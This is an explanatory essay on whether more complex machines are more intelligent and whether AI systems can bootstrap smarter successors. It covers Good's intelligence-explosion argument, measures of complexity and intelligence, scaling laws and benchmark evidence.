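# Does greater complexity make machines more intelligent, and can machines bootstrap smarter ones?

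## The argument that complex machines can build smarter ones

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which in turn design better ones, and soon far surpass human abilities. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. For decades it remained speculation because no machine could do much of the work of designing another. But in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on several claims that forecasts often treat as one, including the claim that more complex machines are more intelligent.

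### Turing, von Neumann and Good

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a program that could pass for a person in a written conversation, and he guessed that it would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, about sixty people would have to work for fifty years without discarding any of their work. As a faster method, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

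The teacher of this "child machine" would reward behaviour to make it more likely to recur and punish it to make it less likely. Turing saw that such signals carry little information, so he wanted other channels of instruction as well. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the better learners. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and expected it to be faster than evolution because a person can trace a weakness to its cause. He left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logic built in.

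Turing also compared minds to atomic piles, which were early nuclear reactors. A stray neutron causes a disturbance that dies away in a small pile but grows in a large enough one. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put into them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, and that a few are supercritical. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but did not offer the comparison as a proof. He was bolder by 1951, when he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

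The mathematician John von Neumann thought that machine construction had a critical size. In lectures from 1949, later published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he held that machines below this size can build only machines less complex than themselves, while above it construction can become "explosive". He used "complexity" to mean how involved a thing's purposive operations are, and expressly not how involved the thing itself is. A complex machine in this sense is capable by definition, so his claim leaves open whether more components make a machine more capable. He suspected that a crude count of parts would also show a threshold, but admitted that the whole idea would stay vague until someone defined complication properly.

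The best-known version comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge quoted in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

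Good described a single step. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes the repetition it implies, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its predecessor at all intellectual work, including building AI.

### How people make an AI model today

Current AI systems have more in common with Turing's child machine than with the fifty-year program he wanted to avoid. Engineers write code that sets up a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each unit passes numbers to units in the next layer through connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the network's parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. Before training, the parameters are arbitrary and the network's output is useless.

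Training sets the parameters in stages. During pretraining, a language model processes a very large body of text and predicts each next fragment. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar, facts and patterns of argument that nobody programmed into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers use the term "compute" for the amount of calculation available for such work or used in it.

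Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the tendencies behind attempts that earn a reward. Sometimes the reward reflects people's preferences between answers; in mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right. A reward conveys little information, as Turing remarked, which helps explain why pretraining comes first and supplies most of the knowledge that rewards then refine. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which improves results on hard problems but takes more compute each time the model is used.

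Researchers measure the product with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench gives a model the code and a bug report from a real software project, and the model must produce a change that fixes the fault and passes the project's tests. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that scores rose from the low single digits to near 100 per cent in two years. Once scores are that high, a benchmark can no longer show which of two good models is better.

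A designer, human or machine, builds a successor by writing training code, selecting data, setting up rewards and running experiments to find out which changes help, not by choosing billions of parameters one by one. A short specification can yield an enormous network, so the size of the finished machine is a poor guide to how much anyone had to design. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the passage from human-level to superhuman AI, distinguishes three ways AI can contribute: producing better code and designs (including chips), producing better data, and dividing the work among many specialised systems.

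### The five premises

Good's argument is about intelligence and does not depend on the claim that complexity produces it. Forecasts often add that claim before his argument because it suggests that building something bigger is an easy way to start the process. With this addition, the full argument has five premises.

1. A more complex machine is a more intelligent one.
2. A more intelligent machine is a better designer of machines.
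3. A machine can design one more complex or more intelligent than itself.
4. Each gain helps the next enough that progress does not die out.
5. No other input runs short.

Even if Premise 1 is false, machines could still bootstrap, that is, use their present ability to produce a more able version or successor. They would need only a better design of the same size or smaller. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text by a factor of 700. An AI system that found improvements like these would raise its successor's ability without adding any machinery.

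Even if premise 1 is true, it does not imply that machines can bootstrap smarter ones. Engineers could build larger and more intelligent machines for a century without any of those machines taking part in the design. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, does not count buying extra memory as recursive improvement, because it does not make a system better at improving itself. A system that engineered a faster kind of memory would qualify.

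For Good, premise 2 was true by definition, since an ultraintelligent machine beats people at every intellectual activity and design is one of them. Real systems have uneven abilities. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, while large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. A model could thus improve on many benchmarks but gain little at deciding where research effort should go. Cunningham and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which systems improve at AI research tasks without improving much at the wider range of economically valuable work. Such systems could bootstrap within a narrow field and still fall well short of Good's machine.

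Premise 3 also requires more than a machine that is a better designer than its predecessor. If people built a machine exactly as intelligent as themselves, that machine could presumably build another as intelligent as itself. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that this does not imply that either the people or the machine could go on improving without limit. He notes that sceptics call the belief in a machine that could do so the "bootstrap fallacy".

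A machine that builds a smarter one may start a process that soon stops. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster and is applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. Each faster version is a real case of self-improvement, and premises 1 to 3 can all hold even when the improvements run out like this.

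The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing assumption explicit. As Yampolskiy recounts, Chalmers argued by mathematical induction: if each system can produce a slightly more capable one, then after enough generations the result is superintelligent. The induction relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next system. Without it, improvement could continue forever and still amount to little. If every gain were half the size of the one before, the sum

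1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

would never exceed 2, and the whole endless line of machines would stay within twice the first gain. Good's "unquestionably" passes over this possibility. Cunningham and colleagues object that no explosion need follow if new ideas become harder to find as research advances.

Premise 4 concerns the supply of improvements, and premise 5 concerns everything else that research needs. Either premise can fail while the other holds. A laboratory might have plenty of promising ideas but too few chips to test them, or it might have enough chips but no ideas left worth testing. Chan and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks, including compute for experiments, data for training, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time. A training run, for example, can last three months or more, however capable the system that started it. Any one of these bottlenecks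 can limit progress even when every other input is plentiful, so a millionfold increase in automated researchers might produce far less than a millionfold increase in results.

### Feedback, acceleration and explosion

Writers on the subject use the same terms for outcomes of very different strength, most of all "recursive self-improvement." Anthropic uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that no system has reached that point. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces an older sense to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who required that a system improve its ability to improve, not only its performance on tasks. Ord applies the term far more broadly, including to cases where people still do nearly all the work or the gains quickly taper off.

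The wide sense suits testing whether the argument succeeds, because its definition doesn't assume success. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is repeated bootstrapping, in which each improved system helps make the next improvement. How much each system helps, and how long this continues, is still unknown.

The weakest of the possible outcomes is feedback, in which a system's output later becomes its input. Feedback is common. For decades, better computer chips have run better chip-design software, which has helped engineers design better chips, but this loop has not led to runaway improvement.

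Self-sustaining acceleration is much more demanding. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a state in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The test is whether the percentage growth rate still rises when staff and chips are held constant. Steady exponential growth fails this test because a quantity that doubles every year grows by a larger amount each year but at the same percentage rate.

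"Intelligence explosion" has at least three definitions in recent use. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as exponential growth in capabilities, which need not count as acceleration under the previous definition. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic, AI-driven speed-up that fits years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues adopt the strict mathematical definition, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

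A toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord describes, shows how a quantity could do that. Suppose AI systems do all the research that doubles computing speed, and suppose the first doubling takes two years. The researchers themselves now run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

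and infinitely many doublings fit inside it. Now let the waits shrink more slowly, with one year for the first doubling, half a year for the second, a third of a year for the third. A thousand doublings take about seven and a half years and ten thousand take nearly ten. Growth speeds up without end, yet there is no date by which it becomes infinite.

The two cases differ in generation time, meaning the time it takes to get from one system to its improved successor. Ord proves that, when improvement comes in separate steps, an explosion in the strict sense requires that generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that their sum is finite, and that capability has no upper bound. The size of each gain matters surprisingly little. If every generation takes three months, no gains, however large, can produce infinite growth by any date, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite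 period.

Software loops run faster than hardware loops because a company can start using an improved model almost immediately, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Neither kind of loop is likely to be instantaneous. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and he treats the vertical line on the graph as a sign that the model must break down before that date. All five premises could therefore be true without the process meeting the strict definition. But it would easily meet Chan and colleagues' definition if a new generation arrived every three months and each brought large enough gains.

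## What complexity and intelligence mean

According to premise 1, a more complex machine is more intelligent, but both terms have several meanings. The Technium's *The Arc of Complexity* reports that the physicist Seth Lloyd has counted 42 mathematical definitions of complexity. They offer little help in deciding whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747. Four senses matter most for arguments about machine intelligence, and an object can rank high in one and low in another.

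### Four senses of complexity

Hardware complexity is the amount of machinery in a system, which engineers can measure by counting components, parameters or operations. Doubling a neural network's parameters doubles its hardware complexity by parameter count, even if the extra parameters do nothing useful.

Design complexity is the number of parts that a designer must specify and how strongly those parts depend on one another. A wall of ten thousand identical bricks has little of it. A mechanical watch has only a few hundred parts but far more design complexity, because a change to one gear forces changes to others. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes the popular image of complexity as a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears. That image doesn't distinguish complex hardware from complex design, since it leaves open how many of the gears someone had to design separately.

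Description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A trillion zeros have a short description, because a program of a line or two can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. The choice of programming language usually matters little, since a program can include a translator from another language, which adds a fixed length. No general procedure can compute an object's exact description length. But the length of any program that produces the object is an upper limit, so researchers look for short programs to get a tighter limit.

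The definition allows the program unlimited time and memory, which leads to odd rankings. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that if the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, a program of about that length could in principle produce the whole history of the universe. A program that produced only the Earth would have to be far longer, because it would also have to specify the Earth's location. Disorder also makes the description longer. The Technium remarks that, by this standard, a chopped-up piece of hamburger is more complex than the same meat in a living cow.

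Learned structure excludes disorder and consists of the regularities that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call the amount of this structure "epiplexity" in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Earlier measures had a similar aim. Logical depth is the time a nearly shortest program takes to produce an object, and effective complexity is the length of the object's description once the random part is removed. Finzi and colleagues object that such measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message is not random to such an observer, who could recover the text by trying every key, but a real reader without the key can learn nothing from it.

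Computational complexity is a separate notion. It measures how hard a problem is, not how intricate a machine is, usually by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve the problem grows with its size. Recovering two large prime numbers from their product takes vastly more steps than multiplying them, at least with the published methods for ordinary computers, but a program that tries every possible divisor is only a few lines long. A very simple machine can therefore work on a very hard problem. Limits on how efficiently problems can be solved apply even to a superhuman AI, but *From AGI to ASI* notes that these limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions can take far less computation.

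### How researchers measure learned structure

Epiplexity is based on describing data in two parts: a program that captures the patterns, and a record of whatever the program doesn't predict. For the sequence 010101…, a tiny program predicts everything. For coin flips, no pattern is worth describing, so nearly all the bits go into the record. For English text, a long program that contains spelling, grammar and facts is worthwhile because it shortens the record by more than its own length.

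Let X be the data and T a limit on running time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data within that time, Finzi and colleagues select the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability it gives the data. log₂ 1/P(X) is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help, and E means the average over possible datasets. The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity. The second term is the data's "time-bounded entropy", the part that looks random to an observer with that much time.

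Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers train neural networks instead and read an estimate from the loss curve. The loss is the number of bits needed to record the next fragment of data, given the model's prediction of it. As the model learns, the loss falls. The estimate is the area between the curve and its final level:

epiplexity ≈ sum over all fragments of (loss on that fragment − final loss).

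Suppose a model reads a million fragments and its loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per fragment to 3. The area between the loss curve and the final loss is a triangle of ½ × 1,000,000 × 5, or 2.5 million bits of learned structure. The other 3 million bits under the curve count as random, at least for this model. The loss never falls on coin flips and falls at once on 010101…, so both give almost no area. Text gives a large area because the loss declines slowly over a long period. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a simple model as one "that is learned *quickly*".

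A thought experiment with a sender and a receiver shows how the area relates to the model. Both start with the same untrained network. The sender transmits each fragment of the data using the shortest code given the network's current predictions, and both then train on that fragment. At the end, the receiver has all the data and a trained network identical to the sender's. Subtracting the number of bits needed to send the data using the trained network from the total number sent leaves the number of bits used to convey the network itself.

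Finzi and colleagues present this subtraction as a heuristic, because the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) has since proved that the area is indeed an upper limit on the description length of a network's parameters. The proof measures that length relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm produces, so the limit does not apply to Kolmogorov complexity in general.

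*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method. A "student" model generates candidate training data from its own predictions, and a "teacher" model, usually trained on real data, selects among the candidates. The researchers count only the bits needed to record the selections. Anyone with that record and the student's starting state could repeat the training and recover the student exactly. Where student and teacher agree, recording a selection takes almost no bits, so random detail adds little to the record. The area under the loss curve is typically several times larger than this bit count, but Finzi and colleagues found that the two usually rank datasets similarly.

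One of their experiments shows that equally short rules can produce data with different amounts of structure for a model to learn. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, all equally short to write down. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. Under rule 30, the models made no progress because they could not distinguish the output from randomness. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more structure.

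Epiplexity also depends on the observer. In another test with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly had to learn approximate shortcuts, such as how moving patterns behave when they collide. Past a certain amount of compute, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the model had learned the short rule itself. Finzi and colleagues regard this drop as unusual and expect more compute to reveal more structure in natural data such as text.

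### Four objects compared

A billion random bits take up as much memory as any other billion-bit file. Nobody has to design them, and no bit depends on another. Their description length is close to the maximum for a billion bits, but they have almost no learned structure.

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The rule takes a few lines of code, so even a long and intricate history has a short description if it starts from a simple pattern. Stable blocks, oscillators and travelling "gliders" appear and collide. An observer with enough compute can run the rule, whereas one with less has to learn the kinds of object and how they interact. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of such emergence, but the results for rule 54 make it plausible. The Mandelbrot set, an endlessly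 detailed picture, also has a short description because one short equation generates it. A single swirl within it has a longer description because the program must also specify where to look.

A giant lookup table stores an answer to every possible question and calculates nothing. To cover every sequence of twenty words from a vocabulary of a thousand, it would need 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Yet anyone could change one row without touching the rest. Its description length depends on the answers. If a short program produced them, a slightly longer program can reproduce the whole table by running the short one on every question. If the answers are random, no description can be much shorter than the table itself.

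The size of a large language model's parameter file is a poor guide to the model's description length. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. Its training program and the rules of chess are both short, so a short program could regenerate its megabytes of parameters given unlimited time. An observer who cannot repeat the training has to store what the system learned. Regenerating a language model's parameters also requires its training text, but the parameters still hold far less information than the file has room for. Qiu and colleagues compressed language models to nearly 1 bit per parameter, while training software commonly uses 16 or 32. The size of these models and the amount of training data were balanced to make the best use of compute.

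| Object | Hardware complexity | Design complexity | Description length | Learned structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion random bits | A billion memory cells | Very low | As high as its size allows | Almost none |
| Game of Life, simple start | Grows with the grid | Low | Low | High for an observer unable to run every step |
| Lookup table filled by a short program | Enormous | Many rows, no dependence between them | Low | Depends on the answers |
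| Large language model | Very high | Modest for its size | Far below the size of its parameter file | High |

Description length can fall as hardware grows. Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes to the same loss and found that as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, the number of bits needed to describe the trained model fell. Part of this drop comes from the method, which uses more compute to compress larger models. The researchers think extra compute might also shorten the smaller models' descriptions further.

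### Three definitions of intelligence

The broadest definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent acts, and the environment returns observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

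The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the description length of the environment in bits.
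- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of description, so an environment whose description is 10 bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They distinguish an environment's complexity from its difficulty. For example, if a complex environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does, an agent that does nothing scores as well as any other.

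Critics have focused on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, argues that environments are questions, not answers, and that longer programs are harder questions and arguably deserve more weight. He also proved that the choice of reference machine, the computer used to measure program length, can make the score depend almost entirely on a single environment. For a finite version of the measure, in which environments never repeat a state, Hibbard showed that equal weights give every agent the same score, because past events then carry no information about future ones. An agent is therefore more or less intelligent only relative to some assumption about which environments matter.

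François Chollet makes that dependence explicit. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he rejects a single absolute scale and defines intelligence, over a stated range of tasks, as efficiency at acquiring new skills. For each task his formula has roughly the form

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

which he averages over possible courses of training and over tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information that it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system cannot get from its initial state or from the simplest program that handles the training examples. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's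 proposal, accepts such efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

Benchmark scales are the practical option because they rank models by the tasks they complete, regardless of how they learned to do them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Researchers can then compare models tested on different benchmarks and plot ability against training compute.

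Under these definitions, the same machine can get opposite ratings. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do extremely well on a chess benchmark, but Legg and Hutter give it a very low score because it can only play chess. They rank it below a basic program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. They argue for this ranking from their formula, since nobody can compute the score exactly. The ranking is still a problem for premise 1, because the basic program has far less machinery than Deep Blue. But Legg and Hutter also show that a longer memory and the ability to look a step ahead raise the basic program's score, because they let it exploit regularities it would otherwise miss.

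Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's would give a lookup table very different scores. Legg and Hutter's depends only on behaviour, so a large enough table that stored an excellent agent's action for every possible history would score almost as high as the agent. The table would also get full marks on a benchmark whose questions it covered. Its score under Chollet's formula would be close to zero, because it contains the solutions from the start and doesn't need to generalise. Chollet objects that unlimited priors let developers "buy" performance at any task.

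The theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score because it weighs every computable environment that fits its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. *From AGI to ASI* notes that even if one could, a more specialised model might beat AIXI on a particular benchmark.

### Premise 1 as four claims

None of the three definitions makes a machine intelligent merely because it is complex, so premise 1 needs evidence. In practice that evidence comes mainly from benchmarks, because the other two definitions rely on description lengths that nobody can compute exactly. Chollet's objection to bought skill is a reason to prefer tasks that the machine has not met before. With intelligence measured in this way, premise 1 becomes four claims:

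1. Hardware: of two machines with the same basic design, the one with more parameters or more training compute does better on new tasks.
2. Design: given equal compute and data, the machine with more interdependent parts that someone had to specify does better on new tasks.
3. Description length: the machine with the longer shortest description does better on new tasks.
4. Learned structure: given equal compute, the machine that has extracted more structure from its training data does better on tasks outside that data.

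A longer description does not always make a machine more intelligent. If someone attaches a billion random bits to a program that never reads them, the description grows but the behaviour stays the same. There is also evidence against the weaker claim that extra length helps as long as it is not padding. When Qiu and colleagues compressed models, the larger ones matched the loss of smaller ones with a shorter description. A particular ability might still require some minimum length, but a machine with a longer description would not necessarily be better.

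The claim about learned structure has some direct support. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves first and the other with the final position first. Measured epiplexity was higher in the position-first format, which requires the model to work out which moves could have led to the position. After further training on new tasks, the two kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the position-first models were significantly more accurate at judging which side stood better and by how much. The similar puzzle scores illustrate the researchers' caution that a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a given task.

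Comparisons between kinds of data support the same conclusion. Both research teams measured more learned structure in text than in images, and more than 99 per cent of the information in one image collection was random detail such as exact pixel values. This fits the experience that models trained on text gain a wider range of abilities than models trained on images. It is weaker evidence than the chess experiment, because text and images differ in many other ways, while the two sets of chess data contained the same games.

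## Does more hardware make a machine more intelligent?

The hardware claim, that more parameters or training compute improve a machine of a given design, is the oldest and best-tested part of premise 1. Its early supporters had no broad benchmarks, so they compared computers with the brain.

### Forecasts from the brain's computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. Robot vision programs needed about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and movement as well as a retina does. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he put its power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that figure in the 2020s.

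The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred a figure of 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power by about 2020. He did not think hardware would be enough. He expected researchers to get the software by studying how the brain works, and predicted that a machine would pass Turing's test by 2029.

Moravec's hardware date was about right. A graphics card that costs around a thousand dollars now performs about 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second, still far below Kurzweil's figure. AI has also become very capable on roughly the schedule they expected. *From AGI to ASI* gives examples of recent AI work, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks.

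But companies trained these systems with far more compute than any brain uses, not on cheap brain-equivalent machines. The extra compute is partly why the forecasters turned out to be roughly right about timing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models, some of which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A machine running at Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need over 30,000 years for that. By the same estimate, a brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in its first twenty years. OpenAI used five times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020, yet GPT-3 fell far short of an adult's abilities.

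The estimates also differ a hundredfold on how much computing power equals one brain. Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the data centre equals 15 million brains by Moravec's estimate and 150,000 by Kurzweil's. Neither number indicates what the data centre can do.

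### Faster thinking and better thinking

Faster hardware runs a program in less time but doesn't improve the program. Hall predicted in 2007 that, ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same cost. At that speed, it could write a book in two or three hours and produce a lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Chips have improved more slowly than he assumed. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, which would compound to a factor of about 54 over ten years. At that rate, the lifetime of work would take eight or nine months.

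Hall distinguished speed from the limits of what a mind can learn. He wrote that a chimpanzee will never create even a chimp-level AI, no matter how long it works.

A faster machine can still produce better answers if it can recognise a correct one. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of working. A hundred attempts then give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a thousand make success almost certain. If the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. Models that reason before they answer also produce better answers with more compute. The argument that more hardware lets a machine do things it otherwise couldn't depends mainly on training.

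### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error, called its loss, to its size, data or compute. Common patterns, such as "the" after "of", appear so often that even a small network learns them early. Rarer patterns, such as the steps of a legal argument, require more parameters to store them and more text to supply examples. Extra compute makes it possible to train a larger model on more text, so it can learn these patterns without anyone building the knowledge in by hand. But the remaining patterns become rarer and rarer, so each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before.

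Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss fell smoothly as a power of compute, with some of their trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was about −0.05:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 2.38. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

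Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers then built very large models, including DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion fragments of text.

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

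loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of text fragments. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to read less text.

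To test the formula, the team built Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion fragments. It used about as much compute as Gopher. By the formula, Gopher's limited size added 0.05 to its loss, while its limited data added 0.25. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the predicted loss by 0.03, but its extra data lowered it by 0.09. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most benchmarks and led by about seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects.

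A model can therefore perform worse than one a quarter of its size, so parameter count is not a valid measure of intelligence, even among models of very similar design. Training compute is a better measure if developers divide it sensibly between model size and data. Cunningham and colleagues still treat Hoffmann's formula as the basic model of pretraining, but note that the scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

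### From lower loss to greater ability

A lower loss is useful only if the model also does better at tasks. The ECI, which combines many benchmarks, makes it possible to check this over a long period. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises. The function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 per cent. The researchers estimated these values from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They used no data about compute, but the estimated capabilities still rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

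The public index uses a different scale from the paper. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains, it fixes the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slope of about 6.5 points per natural-log unit of compute, that is, for every 2.72-fold increase. A tenfold increase is 2.3 such units, so it brings

6.5 × 2.3 ≈ 15 points,

or three quarters of the distance between the two anchor models.

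That slope overstates the effect of hardware alone, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms. Ho and colleagues ran a cleaner test on three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, the models shared the same algorithms and data but differed in size and compute. Capability still rose with compute, but the average slope was 0.168 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.22 across all models. A rough conversion based on the two anchor models puts the within-generation slope at 9 to 11 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, rather than 15.

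This is the most direct evidence for the hardware claim, but it comes from only a dozen models, and the slopes for the three generations ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Companies might also tune their models to famous benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results companies advertise with ones they don't. Models did slightly better on the advertised benchmarks, by about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

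A single score also hides uneven abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on software tasks than its overall score predicted, while several Claude models did worse at identifying places from photographs. More compute could raise the overall score while a particular ability lags far behind.

### Newer models that do more with less

More hardware does not necessarily make one model more intelligent than another of a different design. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and reached similar performance with roughly a fifth of the training compute. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about sixfold each year, though the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

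The cost of using models has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. On average, the price of a given score fell 13-fold a year. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66 per cent a quarter. Two years later, it falls by 32 per cent a quarter.

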